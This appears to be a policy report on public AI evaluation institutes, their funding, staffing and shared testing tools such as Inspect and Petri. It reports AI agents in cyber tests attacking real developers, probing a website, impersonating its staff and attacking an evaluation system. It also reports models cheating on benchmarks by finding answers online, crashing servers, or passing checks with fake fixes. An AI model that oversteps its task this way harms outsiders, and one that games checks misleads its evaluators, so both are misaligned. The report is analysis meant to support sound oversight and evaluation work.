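Mythos 5 looks far worse than the rest in the table, at 21% of attempts against 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is probably real, but the percentages are unreliable. The usual error bars assume independent attempts, but most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents used what earlier agents had left behind. The clean record of the other five models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they averaged about nine attempts each. A model that misbehaved in one attempt out of five would still have no incidents in nine attempts about 13% of the time.

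AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which is the level of access that shows a model's full ability. Nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the task. Agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way, so the mistake doesn't explain every case.

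No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, so the incident is poor evidence against the institute's free software. The failures were in a task and the procedure around it. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement fast enough. The 2.5-million-token limit from the international exercise also became outdated. Procedures for testing AI therefore need a review deadline.

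AISI also had a recent warning from its own study of cheating, published on 21 July. The study included a model that attacked the evaluation system when a badly set-up task left it no honest way to succeed. The unsanctioned actions began four days after publication. AISI had known about the earlier case before then, and although four days is too short to redesign an evaluation, it could have turned off internet access or had someone monitor the evaluation.

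### Can AISI still set the standard?

The incident gives developers a legitimate reason to limit what AISI can do with their models. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI said it would review third-party testing of its models, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. The precaution is sensible, but it gives the developer some control over the result. If Alder could require every outside test to stop after 30 steps for safety, an independent evaluator would repeat Alder's mistake.

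A public body that can't run its tests safely has a weak claim to tell others how to run theirs. The developers and private evaluators are in no position to take over that claim, however, because they had similar failures in the same months:

- Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during tests that one outside partner had built. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.
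- OpenAI disclosed an incident on 29 July during a hacking exercise by Irregular, a private evaluator.
- Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents in another private evaluator's test probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff. They did not reach any private data.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says the main difference between its own first three cases and AISI's is that AISI had connected the model to the internet on purpose. AISI knew how its system was set up, which the people running the other tests apparently didn't, but it had also considered the risk and misjudged it.

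AISI handled the aftermath well. On 4 August, a week after the discovery, it published an account that gave the number of attempts, named the two models and listed its own mistakes. It contacted the people and organisations affected. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had already searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. In October, AISI followed up with a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

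Out-Law notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' new tools were. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, because the institute doesn't sell the models, and the disclosure embarrassed it and interrupted its most important cyber work for about two months.

The disclosures also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain. A regulator could ask other developers whether they have reconsidered their own estimates.

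AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it resumed them. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that it had made them, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and that most evaluation work could restart:

1. Agents get internet access only when staff can justify it, and finer controls limit what they can reach.
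2. Monitoring software watches an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task. In July, general security monitoring had raised the alarm only after the fact.
3. Designers assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task can be solved in the intended way.

These changes address the causes AISI identified, and other evaluators could copy them. But the evidence so far that they work comes mostly from AISI and another part of the same government. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, with the scope still to be agreed. METR has the skills, but it now also works inside both companies whose models misbehaved. A national laboratory or another country's institute could usefully join the review.

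The December tests give a first indication of how the repairs are going. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network designed to have no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt cost an estimated $50 in computing, and that a set-up error had given the model a head start.

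Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate above roughly 74%, at 95% confidence, but only for a network containing that error. Nobody can tell from the score how the model would have done without the head start. The error is much less serious than the one in July, since it made a result harder to interpret and harmed no one. Still, AISI published the result two months after reporting that it had made its promised changes, which included better checks on its tasks. AISI's partners in the international network could try each new test before it counts, as the volunteers at Inspect Evals did when they ran each other's evaluations.

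AISI would depend on the companies it tests even if its record were flawless. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute doesn't seek to impose requirements on developers and wants to work with them on practices that could later inform formal standards. That position is realistic for a body that could lose its access at any time, but it also means that developers will help write the practices. A regulator that adopts them should ask which practices AISI wanted and didn't get.

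## Paying for the work and finding the staff

An institute with access to a model still needs people who can test it and money for computing. AISI is fairly open about how much it has of each, but far fewer figures are public for CAISI and the European AI Office.

### What the institutes have to spend

| Body | Latest funding figure | What the figure covers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £60 million in 2026–27 | Research and development only, before extra money in the October 2026 Budget | More than 100 technical staff |
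| CAISI | About $10 million in 2026 | A press figure with no breakdown | No figure |
| EU AI Office's safety unit | No figure | – | No figure; about 40 posts planned for 2027, shared mainly with another unit |

The £60 million comes from DSIT, the science department that AISI belonged to until July 2026. In a memorandum explaining its spending plans to Parliament, DSIT (2026) shows AISI's research and development (R&D) budget falling by £9 million, or 13%, from the year before. The department offered this figure as context, not as a firm commitment. AISI itself gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. That is less than its R&D budget alone in 2025–26, which was £69 million, so the £66 million may be an average or an older number.

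Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that AISI would get £240 million from the government's multi-year settlement. If that money covers the four years of research budgets starting in 2026–27, it comes to the same £60 million a year.

AISI's research budget therefore shrank just as it was finding that good tests need far more computing. In July 2026 it warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

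The government soon reversed the cut. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, without giving the number of years. Spread evenly over the three years left in the settlement after 2026–27, that would be £40 million a year. City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the same Budget set aside £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The new unit will probably compete with AISI for many of the same staff.

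The figure for CAISI comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At the newspaper's exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million, so AISI has nearly nine times as much. The gap may be smaller if CAISI can use staff and laboratories elsewhere in NIST. But AISI's budget figures may also leave out some of its computing, since it has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

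It is hard to compare these sums with what developers spend on evaluation, because the public figures cover all AI spending. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the peer Mike Dixon said in a Lords debate that the leading companies were spending about £500 billion on AI this year. AISI's £66 million is about 0.01% of that. But most of the £500 billion presumably goes on data centres and chips, so the ratio is almost no guide to who spends more on testing, and pay is easier to compare.

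### The funding gap at Inspect Evals

In autumn 2025, AISI was spending very little of its money on Inspect Evals, its public task suite. A team at Arcadia Impact had managed the suite under contract to AISI since January and had delivered work worth about £110,000. As more people used the suite, the team had more bug reports to deal with and more code to review. It had the capacity of 1.5 full-time staff and asked AISI to pay for 3.0, but AISI paid for only 1.2.

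In its public appeal for funds, Arcadia Impact attributes the reduction to AISI's budget constraints and a new requirement to include 20% value-added tax in the contract price. If the fixed price is £60,000, for example, £10,000 goes back to the government and £50,000 pays for work.

Arcadia expected to have £53,000 for September to November. It aimed to respond to contributors within three days for new code or a bug report, and within 24 hours for each later round of comments on the code. Past data suggested that the team needed at least 68 hours of engineering to meet these targets more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have under 45. The appeal doesn't give the period for these hours, but it is probably a week, since 1.2 people working 37.5 hours each come to 45 hours. The 68 hours didn't include urgent requests from prominent users, who sometimes needed an answer within a day.

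The users already had plenty to complain about. Six people at AISI and two at CAISI sent detailed feedback that September, and the team had interviewed more than a dozen other researchers and engineers in June. Arcadia groups the problems under four headings:

- **Quality:** Some evaluations crashed. Others ran normally but gave wrong results, because a tool was badly configured or nobody had noticed the model cheating. Some datasets had faults of their own.
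- **Configurability:** To change the scorer, the solver or the sandbox, users often had to edit the source code, which could introduce new errors.
- **Reliability:** Evaluations depend on other people's software. When the AI company Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of one of its libraries, some evaluations stopped working. In other cases, an update can change how a test behaves without anybody noticing.
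- **Scalability:** Users wanted to run hundreds of copies of a test at once, and struggled to coordinate the runs and handle errors.

Silent failures are the most dangerous kind for a regulator. If an update quietly disabled one of the hacking tools in Alder's test, the AI Office could take the lower score as a sign that the model had become safer. Users who know about this risk check each task themselves before trusting it, so several institutes repeat work that a shared suite should have saved them.

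Arcadia was asking for money, so it had a reason to make the problems sound serious. But its appeal also quotes praise from AISI staff, including one who described the suite as core to their research. The complaints also resemble faults that other people have found. In the institutes' joint hacking test, for instance, a task gave the agent the wrong file name.

Private donors on the charity platform Manifund supplied the missing $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from money he distributes to projects. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested funding of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

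The donations brought the three-month budget to £90,000, enough for about three full-time staff. A year at that level would cost £360,000, roughly half a percent of AISI's £66 million. AISI as a whole could have afforded it, so the shortage was probably in the budget of the team that paid for the contract.

The planned staffing was also weaker than "three full-time staff" suggests, even though governments were using the suite as they prepared to test unreleased models. Only the technical lead would work full time, starting in mid-October. The other five, including an honours student and an engineer at an Australian bank, would work between 4 and 30 hours a week.

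The money was supposed to last until the end of November 2025. Neither AISI nor Arcadia appears to have published who has paid for the work since then. The switch to a register in May 2026 leaves authors to do most of the maintenance on new evaluations, which would make sense if money or reviewers were still short. An author who has finished a degree or changed jobs may have little reason to repair a test that a regulator still uses.

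### Launching a tool and keeping it current

The launch of a public tool gets most of the attention, and it can be cheap. Volunteers wrote much of Inspect Evals because they learned from the work and could show it to an employer. Fixing someone else's broken test at a day's notice earns much less credit, so a public body usually has to pay for it.

Upkeep also costs more with every launch. In the year to October 2026, AISI released a library for experiments in controlling AI agents, tests of whether agents can escape their sandboxes and whether chatbots admit to being AI, the Engineering Playbook, optstop and Transect. Inspect had reached version 0.3.285 by late October. If the last part of that number counts releases, AISI has put out about two a week since spring 2024. Any of these releases can fix or introduce faults in users' evaluations.

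Some of the upkeep is ordinary software maintenance, but someone also has to replace questions that have become too easy, revisit the token limits and run the tasks on each important new model. One model could use 15 billion tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, which would cost $30,000 at an average price of $2 per million tokens, or $300,000 for ten models. The cost for one model is more than half of what Arcadia raised to keep the entire suite going for three months.

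A government could ask developers to cover some of the cost, but then it would depend on them for computing as well as access. Britain plans a similar arrangement for its AI Biosecurity Lab, which will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value. This arrangement may be reasonable for a lab that detects biological threats, but it would be a bad way to pay for an institute that judges those companies' models.

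Maintenance may also get cheaper. AISI's engineers have used leading models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform, and an AI model that can do a day's programming can repair many broken tests. Arcadia's 2025 figure of 68 hours may therefore overstate how long the same work would take now. But people who know the subject still have to check whether a repair changed what the test measures.

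A public body that launches a tool should decide at the start who will maintain it and for how long, and should be willing to retire it. Five maintained evaluation tasks would be more useful to a small institute than fifty neglected ones.

### What it takes to hire an evaluator

To repeat Alder's test properly, an institute would need a security specialist who can choose better hacking tools, an engineer who can run a capable agent safely for 300 steps, and someone who can tell from the transcripts whether the model cheated. It would also need a statistician and, to test for other risks, biologists or chemists. Few people have worked with the newest models, and most of those who have are at the companies that make them.

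AISI has done well at recruiting researchers. The taskforce that preceded it had 14 AI researchers, according to an answer to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. Between October 2023 and February 2024, the institute hired 23 researchers, along with leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. By May its technical team had more than 30 researchers, and it had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the developers. In its July annual report, DSIT (2026) puts the technical staff at over 100 and describes a new recruitment team that brings AI experts into government. The New York Times gives roughly the same number for all employees, but the total is probably higher because AISI also has policy and operations staff.

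Several of the senior recruits had led teams at AI companies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to run OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist, his first government job. One reason he gives for joining is that "coordination is important and under-resourced".

The pay is good for the British civil service. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s advert for a *Research Engineer*, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. AISI reaches the top figure by adding an allowance to a normal government salary. In its 2025 advert for a *Research Scientist - Strategic Awareness*, the £145,000 consists of £68,770 in base salary and £76,230 in "technical talent allowance", and the job is outside the usual pay framework for digital staff. AISI says the allowance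 is paid in the same paycheck and staff can spend it as they like. However, the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary, so it comes to about £19,900 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it applied to the full amount.

AI developers pay far more than AISI. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. Someone who turned down $2 million a year for £145,000 (about $195,000) would give up about 90% of their income. The difference varies because company packages often include shares and may cover several years.

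AISI's total budget is large enough for it to pay its scarcest specialists more, but ministers would have to be willing to defend the salaries. If it paid 100 technical staff the top salary, their pay and pensions would cost about £16.5 million a year before payroll tax, a quarter of its £66 million budget.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right. A rule like this protects the institute's credibility, but it also makes the institute hard to join for the people with the most experience.

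Nationality and security rules further limit whom AISI can hire. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but the middle level of security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every role needs clearance, but those that do may be closed to an American who hasn't lived in Britain long enough, even if that person knows more about a model than anyone in London.

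### Staff who come and go

Some staff describe their time at AISI as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't expect to stay. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ to replace Oliver Ilott. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director in August 2026. By November 2026, the institute listed both Irving and Yarin Gal, a research director, as former leaders.

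Movement of staff between organisations has advantages. People from the companies know how to get good results out of a model, the skill Alder's engineers failed to use. A 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes also provided for transfers of experts. Staff who leave may keep working on the same tools. Jay Bailey, whom Arcadia hired as technical lead for Inspect Evals, had been a founding member of AISI, so he had already used such tests there.

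The field is small enough that people who build evaluations may also work for AI developers. Another engineer on the Arcadia team planned to spend four to eight hours a week on Inspect Evals while also working as a contractor for Anthropic. This doesn't show that the work was bad, and the code is open to inspection. But an evaluator who hopes to be hired by a developer has a reason not to annoy it. Institutes should at least require staff to declare such jobs and keep them from testing that company's models.

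In July 2026 a new British government added to the disruption by abolishing DSIT and moving AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, told the government that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, as long as three generations of leading models. The move may give AISI more influence, since it is now closer to the prime minister. But the government announced it when the institute's staff were already busy, in the same month that agents in one of their tests acted against real people.

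### What Brussels is offering

The European AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks, and it is seeking staff to use them. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications until 8 September for about 40 posts during 2027. The posts depend on budgets the EU has not yet settled, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them.

The Office wants specialists in training large models, software engineering, security, evaluation, auditing, computing infrastructure and forecasting, as well as experts on particular risks such as biological weapons. But the 40 posts also include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and the Office will divide the posts mainly between its AI Safety unit and its unit for regulation and compliance, so the number of new evaluators could be much smaller than 40.

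Successful applicants get a one-year contract, which the Office can extend to a maximum of six years. They must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a general recruitment test. The citizenship rule would exclude Xander Davies, the American who leads AISI's red team, and any British researcher from AISI who isn't also an EU citizen. The call doesn't list a salary, so a candidate with an offer from a developer can't tell from it how much pay they would give up.

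These terms are normal for temporary staff in Brussels, and a six-year limit may not matter much to someone who planned to leave after two. The initial one-year contract is a bigger problem, because a new evaluator could spend much of that year learning the Office's systems and building a first set of tests. The Commission can already enforce the rules, but none of these recruits will start before 2027. Until then, the Office will have to rely on its existing staff and the contractors from its tender, and it needs enough specialists of its own to notice when a contractor's test is wrong.

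## Who uses the tools, and for what

Organisations can take up the public tools to four different degrees, and Alder could stop at any of them:

1. Using the software: Alder runs its own 40 break-ins on Inspect.
2. Running the shared tasks: Alder also runs a public test, such as the hacking exercises in Cybench.
3. Reporting results under a public procedure: Alder follows a public body's rules on step limits, repeated attempts and cheating, and publishes whatever comes out.
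4. Accepting the public result over its own: the AI Office reruns the 40 break-ins and gets 25 successes where Alder got 6, and Alder bases its release decision on the 25.

Using Inspect saves Alder's engineers work, whereas accepting the AI Office's result could make the company miss a release date. So, unsurprisingly, there is plenty of evidence of organisations using the software and very little of anyone deferring to a public result.

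### Using the software

Apollo Research had already run tens of thousands of test problems on its own framework when it switched to Inspect in November 2024. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives reasons for and against the switch. One drawback was that Apollo would lose control over design decisions. Its own framework, for example, had stricter checks for code that handles the wrong kind of data. Apollo would also have to wait for other people to add features, and might spend weeks moving its old tests across and fixing the resulting bugs.

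On the other hand, Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests into its partners' frameworks, and it saw little sense in every team building its own secure sandboxes. The three-month trial also gave it confidence in Inspect's developers, who often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and added many features by the morning after Apollo asked. Apollo expected them to maintain the software for at least a few years.

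A customer would choose a supplier for these same reasons, and none of them depends on AISI having authority over how Apollo tests models.

A ready-made framework is also useful when evaluators have only a few days with a model and can't spend the first one getting their software to work. For its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research had a near-final version of the model for three days and could see the model's reasoning on two of them.

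METR also switched to Inspect from its own tool, Vivaria. METR's *Vivaria* now advises new projects to use Inspect. METR's *Hawk* describes the replacement, a platform for running Inspect evaluations on rented cloud computers. The user lists the tasks, agents and models in a file, and Hawk sets up the isolated environments, runs the tests and stores the results in a database. A METR engineer quoted by UK AISI calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR also works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so AISI's software may well be used in some of the best-informed outside tests of their models.

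The clearest case of government use outside Britain is the American centre, CAISI. Inspect is the framework it uses to run evaluations, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025).

Developers also use Inspect, at least for some tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which reports the company's safety tests of that model, names Inspect as the framework for its Cybench run. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports Cybench again but doesn't name a framework, so it is unclear whether xAI still used Inspect.

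In China, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares 18 models from Chinese and Western companies. The lab used OpenCompass, another open framework, to test coding, reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. It used Inspect for two agent benchmarks, GAIA and a set of programming-contest problems, with Inspect's built-in agent and a limit of 75 messages. Although Inspect is a British government tool, the lab sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones by criteria from a framework it had co-written.

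### Petri, a developer's tool built on Inspect

Anthropic runs Inspect and has also built a new tool, Petri, on top of it. The company released Petri in October 2025 and has since handed it to a nonprofit. Petri tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as one where the model might blackmail somebody to protect its goals. An "auditor" model then creates the setting, simulates the people and tools in it, and adapts to what the tested model does. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults.

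Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models in 111 situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's, though Anthropic notes that Claude's habit of speculating about being tested complicates the comparison. In other runs, models that found evidence of wrongdoing inside a fictional company sometimes tried to report it, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar story pattern. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have concluded something different, so Anthropic recommends reading the transcripts as well.

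Other organisations soon began using Petri. xAI built its internal audit tool from the second version and wrote its own situations for it. AISI used a pre-release version to build evaluations for its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it tested Anthropic's model partly with Anthropic's tool, which was built on AISI's software. This is not improper, since AISI built its own evaluations and anyone can read Petri's code, but it is hard to tell which organisation is setting the standard for the other.

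### Why the user numbers prove little

UK AISI counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect. That is good evidence of a healthy software project, but someone who corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions counts as much as someone who rewrites a scorer. Contributing also doesn't commit anyone to accepting the results of evaluations run with Inspect.

Download counts are also a poor measure of a tool's importance. A company whose automated checks reinstall Inspect 40 times a day adds 14,600 downloads a year, while the AI Office could base an enforcement case on a single download. Stars can understate a tool's importance. Hawk has 52 stars on METR's GitHub page, far fewer than Project Moonshot, although METR tests some of the world's most capable models.

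Published figures for the size of the task suite differ. UK AISI's guide to its engineering work gives more than 200 evaluations, while its list of Inspect extensions gives "over 1000". The two figures probably cover different things, and neither shows whether a developer has ever changed a decision because of a result.

### Running the shared tasks

CAISI, an American agency, runs some of the shared tasks as well as the software. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it tested the Chinese model on FrontierScience, a set of science problems by the American company OpenAI. It used the version from the public suite, with a British institute's code.

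CAISI also used tests from outside the suite. It rebuilt ExploitBench, a university's test of turning software flaws into working attacks, in Inspect. It wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

Organisations often use shared tasks for more modest purposes than setting a standard. According to Manifund, AISI, CAISI, METR and others have used the suite to check that their systems are set up correctly for a new model, or to interpret a surprising result from another test. A regulator could do both without treating any shared task as a standard.

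AI developers also supply tasks. In Inspect Evals, *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* offers 11 tests from Google DeepMind of whether a model can reason about its own environment, and *CyberSecEval 4* adapts a set of security tests from Meta, leaving out two prototypes that need more work. Outsiders can therefore run the companies' tests, but this doesn't show whether Google DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI use Inspect when they decide whether to release a model.

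xAI provides better evidence, because it has published results on the same public tests for two of its models. Besides Cybench, it ran AgentHarm, the test of harmful requests that AISI helped to write, and AgentDojo, the test of hidden malicious instructions.

| Test | What the figure counts | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking exercises solved | 43% | 53% |
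| AgentHarm | Harmful requests the agent went along with | 14% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Successful attempts to hijack the agent | 2% | 33% |

Grok 4.20 did much worse than the older model on AgentHarm and AgentDojo. Its model card doesn't show the decline, because xAI prints the older model's score beside the new one for Cybench but not for these two tests. Readers have to look up the older scores in the earlier card.

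The models' safety may have declined less than the figures suggest. xAI tested Grok 4 with its safety policy and warnings in the model's instructions, but doesn't say in the later card whether it did the same for Grok 4.20. Either way, xAI could still choose the test conditions and which comparisons to publish, even though the task was public.

### Reporting results under a public procedure

A public procedure would limit that freedom. It could require a developer to test the old and new models under the same conditions and publish both scores.

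It would also make results from different organisations comparable. CAISI has tested several models on Cybench, and NIST reports 73.5% for GPT-5, 46.9% for Claude Opus 4 and 40% for DeepSeek V3.1. xAI reports 43% for Grok 4 and, like CAISI, used Inspect. But xAI gives neither the token limit nor the number of attempts, so, given what happened with Alder's 30 steps, ranking Grok 4 between Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 would be unreliable.

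The public institutes have come closest to a common procedure. Three of them started from the same settings in the 2025 hacking exercise. NIST reports that AISI and CAISI later ran the same preliminary cyber evaluations on Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. CAISI also publishes its agent, token budget and margins of error when it tests a model.

Even so, the institutes don't yet measure something as basic as the token budget in the same way. CAISI counts "weighted" tokens:

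weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent might write 200,000 tokens and read 500,000 tokens of new material, with a total input of 10 million because each call resends the conversation. That is 515,000 weighted tokens (200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000), but 10.2 million in a plain count of output plus total input. At that ratio, CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens on its main hacking test could allow nearly 20 million ordinary tokens. Comparing the limit directly with the 50 million in AISI's study would make it look much stricter than it was.

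CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. It thinks the likely reasons are differences in instructions, agents and token budgets. A developer that wanted to report under a public procedure would have to choose which institute's procedure to follow, and neither of xAI's cards cites one.

### When the public result differs from the developer's

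CAISI, a public body, evaluates Chinese open models, and its results can differ from the developer's. DeepSeek's own tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table shows some of CAISI's results for the two models that DeepSeek's tests had rated about equal.

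| Test | Subject | Are the questions public? | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | No | 63% | 46% |
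| PortBench | Software | No | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek's model keeps up on science and mathematics but falls well behind on both private tests. Exposure to some public questions in training could explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it, because the model also falls behind on the hacking test, whose questions are public. It may be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked them based on DeepSeek's results.

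A similar disagreement followed over GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

For the public result to prevail, DeepSeek would have to withdraw or revise its own comparison, and nothing obliges it to. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation that found shortcomings in DeepSeek's models, the US commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek may therefore reasonably doubt CAISI's evaluations, even if they are fair.

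CAISI still relies partly on developers' numbers. To confirm that it had installed the two Chinese models correctly, it checked that it could reproduce the companies' own scores on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. This is good practice, because a badly installed model would look weaker than it is. But it means CAISI is using the developers' results to check its own testing, and a regulator needs to do the opposite.

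Developers cite outside results when these support a release. xAI, for example, relied on third-party testing when it stated that Grok 4 was less capable than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack. None of the cases here includes the harder situation, in which a public institute's disagreement leads a developer to delay a release that its own tests permitted.

### Why developers keep their own tests

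Some of the reasons companies write their own tests are good. A company has to test whether its models follow its own rules, and no public body can do all of that testing for it. xAI, for example, wrote thousands of harmful requests in six languages to see whether Grok 4 followed its refusal policy. Private questions are also less likely to turn up in training data.

Anthropic uses an internal set of tests to compare the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5.1 with those of Mythos 5. If it replaced all of these tests with public tasks, it would have to run its older models on the new tasks or lose the comparison.

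Public tasks also go out of date. In April 2026, Cybench was the only test in xAI's card that required Grok 4.20 to carry out hacking tasks. That month, CAISI was testing DeepSeek's model on the harder CTF-Archive-Diamond, and by July it listed Cybench among its "historical" benchmarks. A developer with a demanding private test would have been right to prefer it to Cybench, but a developer can also keep using an old public test because it is easy to explain and unlikely to cause trouble.

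The strongest motive is probably control over the threshold, the score at which a company must add safeguards or hold a model back. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase cyber risk because it scored no higher on Cybench than the best existing models. Under that rule, each time one company releases a more capable model, the limit rises and every other company may release an equally capable model, however high its score.

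A fixed public threshold would stop this, but it could also stop a release. A developer may therefore be happy to use Inspect, which is free software and imposes no such limit, but not want to adopt a threshold set by someone else.

### One tool, one error

A weakness in Inspect's built-in agent, like a bug in one of its scorers, could skew many evaluators' results at once. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab have both used the agent, so if it handles long tasks badly, both will have underestimated what models can do.

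Faults in widely used tasks have already affected scores. When CAISI searched its old transcripts, it found several:

- On Cybench, GPT-5 found the answer online in three cases and o3 in one. Agents also discovered an answer that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file.
- On CVE-Bench, models have to exploit a particular security flaw. GPT-4o instead knocked a server offline by flooding it with random data, and the scorer counted this as a success. Several models found loopholes in the same tasks.
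- On SWE-Bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the automatic checks but would not have worked as real repairs.

The last of these added only one percentage point to o4-mini's score, and CAISI found successful cheating relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. The Cybench results are more worrying because the only models that succeeded by looking up answers were among the newest and most capable that CAISI examined, so cheating may inflate the scores of future models more.

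The instructions for *Cybench* in Inspect Evals contradict themselves about the default sandbox. A safety warning says the default is a sandbox that can filter internet access, but a later section says it is Docker, with unrestricted access. Docker users must confirm that they understand the risk, which should prevent most of the confusion. The public version also dropped one of the original 40 exercises in March 2026 because of its licence, so two evaluators who both report "Cybench" results may not have run the same test.

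A second evaluator can add much less protection if it uses the same tools as the first. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that each evaluator has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But suppose a fault in the shared software or tasks makes every evaluator miss it 8% of the time, and each evaluator's own mistakes bring its total to 10%. Both then miss it slightly more than 8% of the time. Adding a third evaluator with the same tools would barely lower that figure, while three independent evaluators would all miss the ability only 0.1% of the time.

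Using two frameworks isn't enough to catch mistakes in either one. Shanghai AI Lab ran OpenCompass and Inspect on different benchmarks, so its results from one couldn't be used to check the other. CAISI's version of ExploitBench allows a better check because its results can be compared with those from the university's original on the same problems. However, CAISI adjusted Inspect's agent to closely match the original agent, so both may have the same weaknesses.

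Petri has the same problem with judges. An example in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* uses Claude models as both auditor and judge to test an OpenAI model. Users can choose other models, but if most copy the example, Claude's blind spots will affect results across the industry, including xAI's if its internal tool uses the same judge.

Sharing a tool has the advantage that more people look for faults and everyone can use the fixes. An update to CVE-Bench closed several loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt it. Fifty private frameworks might contain more bugs in total, with fewer people to find them. A regulator that keeps Inspect for this reason could still rerun its few most important tests with different software, a different agent and a different judge.

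## Who controls the tools

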